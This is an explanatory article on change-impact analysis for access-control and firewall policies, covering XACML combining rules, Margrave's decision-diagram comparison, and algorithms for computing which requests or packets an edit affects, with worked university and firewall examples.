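# Change-impact analysis between versions of an access-control policy

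## What it means for a policy edit to change a decision

Change-impact analysis compares the versions of an access-control policy from before and after an edit, and computes which access attempts the two versions treat differently. An access-control policy is a set of rules that determines who may do what with which resource, such as which staff may open a medical record, which program may delete a file, or which computer may send traffic through a firewall. Administrators need this analysis because policies grow long, several people edit them, and the rules interact. Someone who amends an AI system's standing instructions similarly needs to know how the amendment changes the system's conduct.

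### Requests, decisions and combining rules

A request is one attempt at access. It consists of attributes that describe the requester, the action, the resource, and the circumstances, such as the time of day. These terms follow *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a standard policy language from the industry body OASIS. A draft successor from OASIS, *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), keeps most of the terms.

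At its simplest, a rule has a condition, which picks out the requests it covers, and an effect, which is either permit or deny. A policy is a set of rules together with a combining rule, which settles the outcome when several rules match the same request. The policy's decision on a request is permit, deny, or not applicable if no rule covers the request. OASIS also defines a fourth decision, "indeterminate", for errors during evaluation. Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2005), in *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies*, use only the first three, which are enough to define a change.

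Most of the literature relies on these combining rules:

- Deny-overrides: the decision is deny if any rule denies. Failing that, it is permit if any rule permits. Failing that too, it is not applicable.
- Permit-overrides: the same procedure with permit and deny exchanged, so that a single matching permit rule decides the matter.
- First-applicable: the evaluator takes the rules in their written order and stops at the first one that covers the request. That rule's effect is the decision.

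Fisler and colleagues point out that the three procedures can give different decisions only if some request satisfies the conditions of two rules with opposite effects.

When a policy returns "not applicable", the software that guards the resource must decide whether to allow access. In the 2026 draft, OASIS leaves the behaviour of a basic enforcement point undefined in this case, but also describes a "deny-biased" one, which refuses access. Amazon's cloud service also refuses. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* distinguishes an explicit deny, where a matching statement refuses the request, from an implicit one, where no statement allows or refuses it. Both block the request, but they behave differently when a further policy applies.

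### The changed requests

Let R be the set of all possible requests. A policy is then a function P that assigns a decision to every request r in R, and the edited policy is another such function, P′. The changed requests are

Δ(P, P′) = { r ∈ R : P(r) ≠ P′(r) }.

Two parts of this set matter most to the people whom the policy governs:

New access = { r ∈ R : P(r) ≠ permit and P′(r) = permit }

Lost access = { r ∈ R : P(r) = permit and P′(r) ≠ permit }

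An edit can change the decision on a request without granting or removing access. If a policy can return permit, deny or not applicable, there are nine ordered pairs of decisions before and after the edit, and six of them are changes. Two of the six end in permit (new access) and two begin with permit (lost access). The other two, from deny to not applicable and from not applicable to deny, count as changes even though neither version permits the request.

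*Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) expresses the same comparison in logic by encoding each policy as a formula that is true of exactly the requests the policy allows. It then checks, in each direction, whether some request satisfies one formula but not the other. If such requests exist in both directions, the policies are incomparable, because the edit allows some requests that were previously denied and denies some that were previously allowed. If they exist in only one direction, one version is strictly more permissive. If there are none, the two versions allow the same requests, even if their wording differs. *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies* (2016) treats equivalence similarly, using a relation it calls coverage. Two policies that cover each other establish the same authorisations.

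Fisler and colleagues do not rank new access as more or less dangerous than lost access. A change from deny to permit often signals a leak, but when an edit is meant to publish information, a change from permit to deny is the suspicious one.

### Faculty and contractors

The effect of an edit can depend heavily on the combining rule. For example, a university's policy has one rule, which permits faculty to view grades. An administrator adds a second, which denies contractors permission to view them. Only two attributes matter here, whether the requester is faculty and whether they are a contractor, so there are four combinations to check.

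| Requester's roles | Before the edit | After, under deny-overrides | After, under permit-overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable |
| Faculty only | permit | permit | permit |
| Contractor only | not applicable | deny | deny |
| Faculty and contractor | permit | deny | permit |

Under deny-overrides, the edit changes two of the four decisions. A person with both roles, such as a visiting lecturer on a service contract, goes from permit to deny and loses access. A contractor who is not faculty goes from not applicable to deny. Under permit-overrides, only the decision for the contractor who is not faculty changes, because the permit rule still overrides the deny rule for the lecturer. If the university's software treats "not applicable" as refusal, that contractor could not view grades before the edit either, so under permit-overrides the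 edit removes no one's access.

Under first-applicable, the line gives the results in the deny-overrides column if the administrator puts it above the faculty rule, and those in the permit-overrides column if it goes below. Editing the combining rule alone can also change a decision. With both rules in place, replacing deny-overrides with permit-overrides gives the lecturer access to grades again.

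Changing a decision from "not applicable" to "deny" doesn't affect access if the policy stands alone and the software refuses any request that no rule covers. It can affect access when the policy is combined with others. Suppose that a separate policy permits contractors from an auditing firm to view grades, and that the university combines the two policies by deny-overrides. Before the edit, the original policy did not apply to an auditor's request and the auditing policy permitted it, so the auditor could view grades. After the edit, one policy denies the request and the other permits it, so the request is refused. The edit has reduced the auditor's effective access, meaning what a requester can do once all the applicable policies have been evaluated together, even though it removed no permission from the edited policy. This is the practical reason for distinguishing "deny" from "not applicable".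 On AWS, too, an explicit deny overrides an allow from another policy, while an implicit deny does not.

Errors can also change a decision in a way that a two-column reading of the roles would miss. Suppose the contractor rule requires the attribute "contractor" to be present, and the personnel database fails to supply it for a faculty member who is not a contractor. Under the 2026 draft's version of deny-overrides, a deny rule that ends in an error, combined with a rule that permits, yields "indeterminate". A deny-biased enforcement point then refuses access. Under permit-overrides, the decision is "permit" despite the error.

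Facts about the university can also rule out rows in the table. If it never gives a contractor a faculty post, the last row applies to nobody, and the edit removes no one's access under either combining rule. An analyst can give the tool this fact as an environment constraint, a statement that rules out impossible requests. The tool's conclusion then depends on that constraint being true.

### Why comparing the text is not enough

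The usual way to review an edit is a text comparison, which lists the lines that differ between two versions of a document. Horwitz (1989), in *Identifying the Semantic and Textual Differences Between Two Versions of a Program*, objected that tools such as the Unix utility diff compare the text of programs without considering their behaviour. Her technique separates the changed components of a program that differ in meaning from those that differ only in wording. A semantic comparison of policies likewise compares the decisions two policies produce, regardless of their wording.

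For the contractor edit, a text comparison shows one added line. That line is the same under deny-overrides and permit-overrides because the combining rule is elsewhere in the file and has not changed, so a reviewer who reads only the added line cannot tell whether the lecturer keeps access. A small text change can also have a large effect. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) gives the example of an edit to one directory's permissions, which can change the outcome of requests for every file inside it.

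A text comparison can also err the other way, reporting extensive change when no one's access has changed. *Expressiveness and Convertibility of Rule-Based Access Control Policies* (Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer, 2026) gives an example with abstract conditions, which are replaced here with roles. The first policy has one rule permitting faculty who are not contractors and another permitting registrars who are not contractors. The second has separate rules that permit faculty, permit registrars and deny contractors, with deny-overrides, meaning that a denial overrides any permission. No rule is worded the same in both policies, yet both permit access in the same three of the eight possible combinations of these roles: faculty only, registrar only, and faculty and registrar without contractor.

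But their proof of equivalence depends on a default. Their framework lets the designer of a policy model choose whether to permit or deny requests that no rule covers. Both policies here belong to models that deny such requests, so each can only permit or deny. If "not applicable" is kept as a separate decision, the policies differ in the four situations that include the contractor role, where the shorter policy has no matching rule and the longer one denies. Whether the rewrite is safe then depends on what other policies apply, as it did for the auditor.

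*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports an experiment on dataspaces, in which organisations share data under agreed policies and AI agents may write some of those policies. Of 84 edits to policy text in the test set, 69 changed what someone was allowed or obliged to do and 15 did not. Six further edits reclassified data without changing the policy text, and all six changed who was authorised. Because the researchers built the test set for the experiment, these counts don't estimate how often such edits occur in practice.

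The six reclassifications are a problem for semantic comparison too. If a rule refers to "confidential data" and someone moves a file out of that category, the rule still gives the same decision for any request described by its category, but requests for that file now carry a different category. Comparing the two policy texts as functions would therefore show no difference. To catch the change, an analyst has to compare the classifications as well, along with role assignments and any other data the decisions depend on.

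### Finding changes without a stated requirement

Change-impact analysis compares two versions of a policy, while the more familiar practice of property checking tests a single policy against a property, which is a precisely written requirement such as "no contractor can view grades". A checking tool either confirms that the property holds for every request or returns a request that violates it.

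Under deny-overrides, the edited university policy satisfies this property, so the check succeeds and the administrator may well stop there, without noticing that the lecturer has lost access. A second property, "all faculty can view grades", would have exposed the loss if somebody had thought to write it. Fisler and colleagues observe that lists of such requirements are rarely complete. They describe a company that finds sensitive information on its public website. The administrator quickly alters the policy, reloads the page and sees that the information has gone, but this check doesn't show what else the alteration did.

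Change-impact analysis needs no written requirement because it compares the new policy with the old one. It would return both the lecturer's request and the contractor's. A person would then have to judge whether each change was intended, since neither policy records what the administrator meant to achieve. If the old policy wrongly let students assign grades and the new one still does, the analysis reports nothing because the decision has not changed. Property checking can catch this error if the requirement is written down. An organisation that can state its requirements therefore has good reason to use both methods.

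### The number of possible requests

For two roles, one can find the changed requests by listing every combination and evaluating both versions of the policy on each. But each additional yes/no attribute doubles the number of combinations, so n attributes give 2ⁿ. Fisler and colleagues translated the policy of a working conference-management system and needed 50 such attributes, each recording whether a request contains a particular value, such as a given role or action. That gives 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. At a million requests a second, a program would take about 36 years to evaluate one version of the policy on all of them.

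Not every policy is this large. A security specialist at an American financial institution told the same researchers that typical policies there had between 5 and 20 attribute values, and that the only clear upper bound was about 100. Twenty values give about a million combinations, which a computer can list easily but which are too many for a reviewer to read. A hundred values give about 10³⁰. The researchers estimated that a published case study of a European bank would need at least 432 values.

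These totals are upper limits. Requiring each request to name exactly one action and one resource rules out many combinations, and other environment constraints rule out more, but each additional independent yes/no attribute doubles the number that remain. Where attributes hold file names or dates instead, a complete table may be impossible even in principle, which is one reason later tools use SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula over strings and numbers can be made true. Testing a sample of requests avoids the long table but gives up the guarantee, because the sample may omit the one request that matters. Someone must also know the right answer for each request tested. Margrave, built by Fisler and colleagues, keeps the guarantee by storing a policy as a graph in which combinations that lead to the same decision share paths.

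## 2001 to 2005: comparing policies as decision diagrams

Before Margrave, two lines of research related an old policy to a new one, but neither produced the set of requests whose decisions had changed. Koch, Mancini and Parisi-Presicce used graphs to describe policies that change over time in 2001, and used them again in *Conflict Detection and Resolution in Access Control Policy Specifications* (2002). A graph represents the state of the whole system, with nodes for users, processes, objects and security levels. Rules govern how the graph may grow or shrink, and constraints specify what it must or must not contain. In one example, a policy requires every object to have exactly one security level, while a second, Unix-style policy has a rule for creating objects without a level. The two policies' creation rules conflict if an administrator merges them, and an analyst can find the conflict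 by examining the rules before the system runs. Fisler and colleagues objected that the 2001 work provided no algorithm or tool, and no method for determining from two graphs how a policy had changed.

*Efficient Comparison of Enterprise Privacy Policies* (Backes, Bagga and colleagues, 2004) came closer to comparing decisions. In the privacy policies it covers, a decision may carry an obligation, such as notifying a patient after emergency access to their record. The paper's algorithm tests whether a new policy "refines" an old one. Wherever the old policy allows or denies a request, the new one must give the same decision, with obligations at least as strict. Where the old policy leaves the decision open, the new one may allow or deny the request. A company can use the test to check its policy against a regulation if someone has written the regulation as a policy too.

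Evaluating both policies on every request would take too long, so the algorithm groups requests that match the same rules and compares the policies one group at a time. It returns "true" or "false" and stops at the first failure. A "true" result is reliable, but "false" can be a false alarm because the algorithm has to determine whether one condition implies another. That is too hard to decide in every case, so a practical version may miss some implications.

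This test is more useful for checking compliance than for reviewing edits. When it returns "false", it does not list the requests that changed. Fisler and colleagues also point out that administrators sometimes break refinement on purpose, and learning that they have done so is then of little use. A result of "true" does not guarantee that everyone has kept their access. If "not applicable" counts as an open decision, the test accepts an edit that turns it into "deny", which is the kind of edit that removed the auditor's access to grades in the university example.

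### From rules to a diagram

Margrave reads policies in XACML, the OASIS language, and creates one yes/no variable for each attribute value in a policy, such as "role = faculty" or "action = assign". A request becomes a row of yes/no answers showing which of these values it contains. One small policy in the paper lets faculty assign grades and students receive them. It needs five variables (faculty, student, receive, assign and grades), which have 32 possible combinations of answers.

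Margrave stores the policy's decision for each combination in a multi-terminal binary decision diagram. Each node tests one variable and has a "no" branch and a "yes" branch. Following the branches that match a request, starting from the top node, leads to a terminal that holds the decision. The older binary decision diagrams have only two terminals, true and false. Their ordered form goes back to 1986, when Bryant's *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* restricted the order in which a graph may test its variables and gave algorithms for working on such graphs.

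In Margrave too, every path tests the variables in the same order. For a given order, each function has exactly one diagram, so two policies that give the same decision on every combination of values produce the same diagram, whatever their wording. Identical parts of the diagram appear only once, and several paths can lead into them. In the five-variable example, three paths meet at a single test for "grades". Margrave also drops any test whose two branches lead to the same place, so if the requester is neither faculty nor a student, the path goes straight to "not applicable" without testing the action or the resource.

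The diagram for a single rule begins as a true/false diagram of the rule's condition. Margrave then replaces "true" with the rule's effect and "false" with "not applicable". In *The Soundness and Completeness of Margrave*, Greenberg, Marks and colleagues (2005) describe this construction and prove that, for the part of XACML that Margrave handles, the finished diagram always gives the decision that the policy language prescribes. Their proof covers the translation of policies and uses three decisions, while Margrave itself has a fourth terminal for requests that cannot occur.

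### Combining rules with Apply

A policy usually has many rules, so Margrave must merge their diagrams into one. It does this with a general procedure called Apply, which walks down two diagrams at the same time. Let Node(v, A₀, A₁) stand for a node that tests the variable v and leads to A₀ if the answer is no and to A₁ if it is yes. If both diagrams begin with the same variable, Apply keeps that test and merges the matching branches:

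Apply(Node(v, A₀, A₁), Node(v, B₀, B₁)) = Node(v, Apply(A₀, B₀), Apply(A₁, B₁))

If the first diagram begins with v and the second with a later variable w, Apply tests v first and carries the whole second diagram down both branches:

Apply(Node(v, A₀, A₁), Node(w, B₀, B₁)) = Node(v, Apply(A₀, Node(w, B₀, B₁)), Apply(A₁, Node(w, B₀, B₁)))

Apply uses the combining rule only when it reaches a terminal. Under permit-overrides, a "permit" in either diagram settles the result, even if the other diagram still has tests left. A "deny" in either diagram does the same under deny-overrides, as does a "permit" or "deny" in the first diagram under first-applicable. If a terminal in one diagram doesn't settle the result, Apply continues down the other. Once both diagrams have reached terminals, the combining rule determines the result from the two decisions, as it would for two rules.

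The faculty and contractor rules from the university example are small enough to combine by hand. Let f stand for "faculty" and c for "contractor", with f first in the order, and write P, D and N for permit, deny and not applicable. The rule that permits faculty is Node(f, N, P), and the rule that denies contractors is Node(c, N, D). Under deny-overrides, Apply proceeds as follows:

```
Apply(Node(f, N, P), Node(c, N, D))
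= Node(f, Apply(N, Node(c, N, D)), Apply(P, Node(c, N, D)))
= Node(f, Node(c, Apply(N, N), Apply(N, D)),
          Node(c, Apply(P, N), Apply(P, D)))
= Node(f, Node(c, N, D), Node(c, P, D))
```

The last line matches the deny-overrides column of the earlier table. For someone who is both faculty and a contractor, the path takes the "yes" branch twice and ends at D. Under permit-overrides, the second half of the calculation is shorter because Apply(P, Node(c, N, D)) immediately returns P. The result is Node(f, Node(c, N, D), P), which no longer tests whether a faculty member is also a contractor.

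### Requests that cannot occur

Because each attribute value has its own variable, some combinations describe requests that no real system would send. But XACML allows a request to contain several values of the same attribute, and this caused the first problem Fisler and colleagues found in their own example. Their policy permitted students to receive external (final) grades and had no rule about students assigning them. If a student asked to receive and assign an external grade in the same request, the policy would have permitted it, because the rule about receiving grades applied.

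An administrator can rewrite the policy to block such requests. If the surrounding software never sends them, the administrator can instead give Margrave an environment constraint, for example that each request names exactly one action. Margrave turns the constraint into a true/false diagram and merges it with the policy using Apply. The merged diagram keeps the policy's decision where the constraint is true and leads to the fourth terminal, "excluded by constraint", where it is false. Marking the excluded requests "not applicable" instead would make them indistinguishable from real requests that no rule covers.

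The constraint that an attribute has exactly one value also depends on Margrave having a complete list of possible values. Adding a constraint does not change the running system. As Fisler and colleagues note, the programs that assemble requests must produce only the combinations that the constraints allow, and the organisation's managers are responsible for deciding which roles may overlap.

### The comparison diagram

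Margrave compares two versions of a policy by running Apply again on their finished diagrams. This time, Apply descends until both diagrams reach a terminal, then records the two decisions as an ordered pair instead of letting one override the other. Each version has four possible outcomes (permit, deny, not applicable and excluded), so the comparison diagram can have up to sixteen terminals. Four of these pairs mean that nothing has changed, and the other twelve represent different kinds of change. Fisler and colleagues kept all the pairs because an administrator wants to know how a decision changed as well as whether it did.

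In the contractor example, the old policy is Node(f, N, P) and the new one, under deny-overrides, is Node(f, Node(c, N, D), Node(c, P, D)). Their comparison is:

```
Node(f, Node(c, N→N, N→D), Node(c, P→P, P→D))
```

The two paths that end in a change, N→D and P→D, correspond to the two changed rows of the earlier table. If the administrator adds to both versions the constraint that no contractor holds a faculty post, the P→D path ends in "excluded" for both, and the lecturer's loss of access no longer appears in the results.

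Each node in the comparison comes from a pair of nodes, one from each original diagram, so the comparison can have at most as many nodes as the product of the two diagrams' sizes. Counting terminals, the old diagram here has three nodes and the new one has six, so the limit is 18, and the comparison has seven. The same limit applies whenever Apply merges two diagrams, but a long series of merges could still produce a very large diagram, because the result of each merge is an input to the next.

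An administrator can query the comparison diagram without reading all of it. Margrave can extract one kind of change, such as deny to permit, and list the roles that occur in it. It can also check a property of the change, for example that no changed request involves external grades. Such a property is often easier to write than a requirement for the whole policy, because it describes only the intended scope of one edit.

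### Teaching assistants and external grades

Fisler and colleagues demonstrated the comparison on a policy based loosely on Brown University's rules for grades. In the starting version, faculty may view and assign both internal and external grades, and students may receive external ones. Environment constraints limit each request to one action and one resource, and rule out anyone being both faculty and a student. An administrator then adds teaching assistants and carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. The administrator meant to let them view and assign only internal grades, since faculty must take final responsibility for external ones.

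Margrave's comparison of the two versions consists of a numbered key of attribute values and eight lines of digits. One of the lines reads `00101001 N->P`. Each digit shows whether the value in that position is present in the request:

| Position | Attribute value | Digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | role: faculty | 0 |
| 2 | role: student | 0 |
| 3 | resource: external grades | 1 |
| 4 | resource: internal grades | 0 |
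| 5 | action: assign | 1 |
| 6 | action: view | 0 |
| 7 | action: receive | 0 |
| 8 | role: teaching assistant | 1 |

In this request, a teaching assistant who is neither faculty nor a student tries to assign an external grade. No rule in the old policy covered the request, and the new policy permits it. All eight lines are changes from "not applicable" to "permit", and four of them have a 1 in the third position. An administrator who knows that the edit should not have touched external grades can see the mistake there, even without a written requirement.

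The eight lines represent four new permissions, to view and to assign each of the two kinds of grade. Each permission appears twice, once for teaching assistants who are students and once for those who are not. Brown University's Margrave tutorial, *The impact of adding TAs*, makes the same comparison with eleven variables. It also produces eight lines, but each contains a dash, meaning that the variable in that position may be either yes or no, so each line covers two combinations. The number of lines depends on how Margrave encodes the policy, so it is a poor measure of how much access an edit has granted.

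After the administrator corrects the mistake, a comparison with the starting version shows changes only for teaching assistants and internal grades. The next edit lets members of faculty families enrol in classes and receive external grades. All the resulting changes concern receiving grades, as intended, but some of the changed requests come from people who also have the faculty role. An administrator might then think of a professor married to another professor, who could both assign and receive external grades. Fisler and colleagues added another environment constraint, which excludes anyone who holds both roles. This removes these cases from the analysis, but the university still has to ensure that nobody holds both roles, or find another rule for such couples.

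The researchers conclude that close reading of the output can reveal most of the errors that property checking found in the same series of policies. Their example shows only that the output contains evidence of each error. The researchers knew where the errors were, the policies were small, and they did not test whether other people would spot the errors. The administrator also needs to know that teaching assistants should not handle external grades, which is the same knowledge needed to write the property. The comparison helps by presenting the suspicious request first, since most people find it easier to object to a concrete case than to think of every requirement in advance.

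### A conference manager's policy

Fisler and colleagues ran a test on the policy of a working system, Continue, a web application for submitting, reviewing and discussing conference papers. Krishnamurthi had written the first version of Continue, and several conferences had used it. Its developers adopted a role-based policy after testing revealed errors that arose when one person held conflicting roles. They wrote that policy in a language of their own, and the researchers translated it into XACML.

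The policy had 50 variables, too many to list every combination, but its diagram had only 1,268 nodes, and environment constraints reduced that to 817. Reading the policy and building the diagram took about two seconds, and applying the constraints took 20 milliseconds. Comparing the two versions' diagrams took 2 milliseconds and produced a diagram of 1,133 nodes. If each version had 817 nodes, the theoretical limit would have been about 667,000.

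These figures show that the method could handle a real policy of this size on an ordinary computer of the time. It is unclear how useful the results were, because the paper doesn't describe the edits between the versions or what the comparison revealed about them. The researchers also checked twelve properties against the policy and reported errors, some of which came from their own translation while others looked like genuine bugs.

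### The alternatives they rejected

Fisler and colleagues first tried a more obvious representation, disjunctive normal form. This is a list of alternatives joined by "or", each a series of conditions joined by "and". Their prototype produced formulas too large for practical use. For example, suppose that a first-applicable policy has ten deny rules above a permit rule, and that each deny rule has three conditions which appear in no other rule. The permit rule takes effect only if every deny rule fails on at least one condition. Since each deny rule can fail in three ways, a full list of alternatives has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, entries. A decision diagram can test the deny rules one after another with 30 nodes.

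They also tried Alloy, a modelling language with a tool that searches for examples up to a size the user sets. If the search finds no problem, larger cases may still contain one. A natural Alloy model also represents people, roles and rules as separate objects, which adds variables. When the researchers modelled policies this way, Alloy ran out of memory before it could handle even a third of the Continue policy.

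Other researchers had used Alloy with plain yes/no variables instead. Fisler and colleagues considered this unsatisfying because each sub-policy would need an extra variable and users could explore the results only in Alloy's own viewer. Their evidence against the first kind of model is strong, at least for their own encoding. But they report no timings for the yes/no variant, so only their arguments support preferring diagrams to the satisfiability solvers inside Alloy.

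### What limits the method

The size of a decision diagram depends heavily on the order of its variables. For example, a policy for ten projects might permit a request if the requester is a member of a project and asks for that project's files. If the diagram tests membership of the first project, then the first project's files, then membership of the second, and so on, it needs 20 tests. If it tests all ten memberships before any of the files, it needs 2,046 tests, because it must keep track of every possible set of memberships. Each further project adds two tests in the first case and roughly doubles the total in the second.

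Fisler and colleagues acknowledge that Margrave's performance on large policies depends on finding a good variable order. They were optimistic because engineers regularly use decision diagrams to verify systems with hundreds of variables, and the European bank's policy is in that range, with at least 432 attribute values. But they did not run Margrave on that policy, and the largest one they report on has 50 attribute values.

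The 2005 paper also covers only part of XACML, leaving out complex conditions, requests with several requesters, hierarchies of resources, and differences between types of data such as text and numbers. A version that Brown University released in August 2005 added support for conditions, but the download page warned against using Margrave to verify policies for real applications. The proof of correctness does not protect against errors caused by malformed files. Margrave does not check a file's syntax, and on a malformed file it might appear to work while giving incorrect results, according to Brown University's *Simulated FAQ*.

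Even when the analysis is correct, the output is hard to read. Fisler and colleagues describe it as not yet refined enough for end users. They suggest removing redundant lines, grouping the results by attribute, and tracing each change back to the part of the policy file that caused it, a problem later researchers have returned to. A careful reader can manage eight lines without such help, but an edit to a policy with 50 variables could produce far more.

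A deeper limitation is that Margrave treats each attribute value as a symbol with no meaning of its own. If one rule applied to requesters over 18 and another to requesters over 21, Margrave would need two unrelated yes/no variables, and the comparison could include requests from people who are over 21 but not over 18. An administrator can rule out these requests with an environment constraint, but would need one for every such relation between values. Representing the data directly would make the diagrams grow enormously, so the researchers suggested combining Margrave with other reasoning tools instead. A later version, presented in *Margrave Query Based Policy Analysis*, uses first-order logic, which is more expressive but slower.

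## 2006 to 2010: firewalls, first-order logic and tests built from changes

Firewall policies consist largely of numerical ranges, which Margrave's yes/no variables handled badly. A firewall stands between a private network and the internet and decides which packets (small units of data) may pass. Each packet is a request, described by a few numbers in its header. Firewalls usually check five of them: the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports (numbers that direct traffic to a service such as email), and the protocol. These fields take up 104 bits, which gives 2¹⁰⁴, or about 2 × 10³¹, possible packets, according to *First Step Towards Automatic Correction of Firewall Policy Faults* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2010).

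A firewall rule specifies a range of values for each packet field and either permits or denies the packets that fall within all of the ranges. Firewalls typically combine rules by first-applicable, meaning the first rule that matches a packet determines the outcome. The last rule usually matches every packet, in which case the result is never "not applicable".

### How rule order spreads the effect of an edit

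Let Mᵢ be the set of packets that match the condition of rule i. The rule decides only those that no earlier rule matches:

Eᵢ = Mᵢ \ (M₁ ∪ … ∪ Mᵢ₋₁)

An edit near the top of a policy can therefore change the effect of a rule hundreds of lines below, even though that rule's text is unchanged. Chen and colleagues describe wrong rule order as a common fault, which arises when an administrator adds a rule at the beginning without checking how it interacts with the rest. Repairs carry the same risk, because correcting one rule affects all the rules after it.

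The three-rule firewall below shows how much the position matters. To keep the numbers small, it checks only the source address and the port, each from 0 to 99, so there are 10,000 possible packets.

| Rule | Source | Port | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60–79 | any | deny |
| 2 | any | 25 | permit |
| 3 | any | any | deny |

Rule 1 blocks a network known for attacks, rule 2 lets in email from everyone else, and rule 3 denies all other traffic. The administrator then inserts a new rule between rules 1 and 2 to let a partner organisation at addresses 50–69 use ports 20–29.

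The inserted rule matches 200 packets but changes the decision on only 90. Rule 1 still denies the 100 packets from addresses 60–69, and rule 2 already permitted the ten remaining packets that go to port 25. If the administrator had put the same rule at the top, it would have changed 190 decisions and opened ten ports to half of the blocked network. It would have changed none at the bottom, because rule 3 matches every packet first.

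The order of rules does not matter if they all have the same effect. *Boolean Expressions in Firewall Analysis* (Hamilton, Roughan and Nguyen, 2022) discusses whitelists, in which every rule permits something and a default denies the rest. An administrator can add a rule to a whitelist without working out where it belongs. Many firewalls mix permit and deny rules, however, and their administrators need a tool that takes order into account.

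### Firewall rules as formulas over bits

Firewall researchers could compute changed requests some years before Margrave did so for XACML policies. Hazelhurst's *Algorithms for Analysing Firewall and Router Access Lists* (2000) presented a prototype that turns a list of rules into a binary decision diagram with one yes/no variable for each bit. The diagram uses 83 variables, with 32 for each of the two addresses, 16 for the port and 3 for the protocol.

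The prototype builds the formula for the permitted packets recursively:

```
allowed(empty list)             = false
allowed(permit rule, then rest) = match OR allowed(rest)
allowed(deny rule, then rest)   = (NOT match) AND allowed(rest)
```

The formula for a rule list accounts for rule order, since a deny rule removes packets only from what the rules below it allow. If O is the formula for the old rules and N is the formula for the new rules, new access is N AND NOT O, and lost access is O AND NOT N. Hazelhurst converted a list of just over 430 rules from a commercial internet provider in about 20 seconds. He thought analyzing modifications was probably the most useful part of the tool.

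Reading the answer was harder. The prototype translates the diagram back into a table of addresses, ports and protocols, whose size depends on which column comes first. Hazelhurst found that starting with port and protocol gave the smallest tables, while starting with addresses gave huge ones. A large set of rules produced a very large table whichever column came first. Part of the difficulty is that a single range can need several binary patterns. Ports 23 to 27, for example, need two, one for 23 and one for 24 to 27.

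### Building a firewall decision diagram

Alex Liu and Mohamed Gouda avoided this by testing whole fields instead of bits. Their method appears in the University of Texas System patent *System and method of resolving discrepancies between diverse firewall designs*, which claims priority from June 2005. In a firewall decision diagram, each node tests one packet field, and each edge leaving the node carries a set of that field's values. The sets on a node's edges do not overlap, and together they cover every possible value. No path tests the same field twice. Each packet therefore follows exactly one path to a decision.

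An administrator can also read each path back as a rule. These rules never overlap, so their order doesn't affect the policy.

The construction algorithm adds the original rules one at a time, starting with the first. Suppose that a rule covers the set S of source addresses, and that the diagram so far begins with a node that tests the source. The algorithm does the following:

- If some values in S are not on any existing edge, it creates a new edge for them, leading to a path for the rest of the rule.
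- If an existing edge has no values in common with S, it leaves that edge alone.
- If an existing edge lies entirely within S, it adds the rest of the rule to the part of the diagram below that edge.
- If an existing edge lies partly within S, it splits the edge in two and copies the part of the diagram below it. It then adds the rest of the rule only to the copy that falls within S.

It repeats these steps for each remaining field in turn. When it reaches an existing decision, it leaves that decision in place because an earlier rule already determines what happens to those packets.

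For the three-rule firewall, rule 1 creates one source edge, 60–79, which leads to "deny" for every port. Rule 2 covers all sources, so the algorithm creates a new edge for 0–59 and 80–99, below which port 25 leads to "permit". It also adds rule 2 below the 60–79 edge, where the packets to port 25 remain denied. Rule 3 fills in the missing ports. Without the splits that make no difference, the result is:

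```
source 60–79          → any port: deny
source 0–59, 80–99    → port 25: permit
                        other ports: deny
```

After the insertion, the diagram has a third branch:

```
source 60–79          → any port: deny
source 50–59          → ports 20–29: permit
                        other ports: deny
source 0–49, 80–99    → port 25: permit
                        other ports: deny
```

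### Shaping and comparing two diagrams

These two diagrams divide the source addresses at different points, so their branches do not correspond. The shaping algorithm makes them correspond without changing any decision. It first turns each diagram into a tree in which every edge carries a single interval. If one tree tests a field that the other skips, the algorithm adds a node for that field to the tree that lacks it, with one edge covering all the values. Then it goes through the intervals of both trees in ascending order, and wherever one interval ends before the other, it splits the longer one.

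For sources 50–59, the old diagram divides the ports into 0–24, 25 and 26–99, and the new one divides them into 0–19, 20–29 and 30–99. The first interval in each starts at 0, but the new one ends at 19, so the algorithm splits the old one into 0–19 and 20–24. Next it compares the old 20–24 with the new 20–29 and splits the new one after 24. It continues this way up to 99, and both diagrams end up with the same five intervals.

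| Port, for sources 50–59 | Old decision | New decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | deny | deny |
| 20–24 | deny | permit |
| 25 | permit | permit |
| 26–29 | deny | permit |
| 30–99 | deny | deny |

The comparison algorithm now only has to check each path against its counterpart and report those with different decisions. In this example it reports two, which together cover the 90 packets whose decisions changed.

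Margrave's Apply procedure produces the same kind of result without shaping the diagrams first. Shaping copies parts of the diagram that several paths could have shared, so the diagram takes up more space. However, shaping also lets each difference be written as a range of values for each field, which an administrator can read directly.

Liu and Gouda intended the comparison for a slightly different purpose. Two teams would design a firewall from the same written requirements, and the tool would show where their designs disagree. In the patent's example, the firewall must let a mail server receive email, block packets from a malicious domain, and accept other packets. The comparison finds three disagreements, which the patent states as questions. One is whether computers in the malicious domain should be able to send email to the mail server. Team A's firewall blocks this and Team B's allows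 it.

The requirements do not settle which sentence takes priority there, so neither team has necessarily made a mistake. The comparison shows this gap with a concrete case. The teams also disagree about traffic from outside the malicious domain to the mail server on every port except 25. This disagreement covers an enormous number of packets, but it can be stated in one line and resolved with a single decision.

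### What each kind of edit changes

An administrator who is revising a firewall already has a policy and a particular change in mind. Liu (2007), in *Change-Impact Analysis of Firewall Policies*, presented algorithms that take these two inputs and compute the exact impact, so that the administrator can check the change before committing it. The changed packets for each kind of edit follow from the first-applicable rule:

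| Edit | Packets whose decision changes |
|---|---|
| Insert a rule before rule i | Packets that match the new rule and none of rules 1 to i−1, if the old policy decided them differently |
| Delete rule i | Packets in Eᵢ for which the next matching rule has the opposite decision |
| Reverse the decision of rule i | All packets in Eᵢ |
| Widen the condition of rule i | Newly matching packets that no earlier rule matches, if the old policy decided them differently |
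| Narrow the condition of rule i | Packets in Eᵢ that no longer match, if the next matching rule has the opposite decision |
| Swap rules i and i+1 | None if both have the same decision; otherwise, packets that match both rules and no earlier one |

Moving a rule past several others amounts to a series of swaps, and each packet changes at most once along the way.

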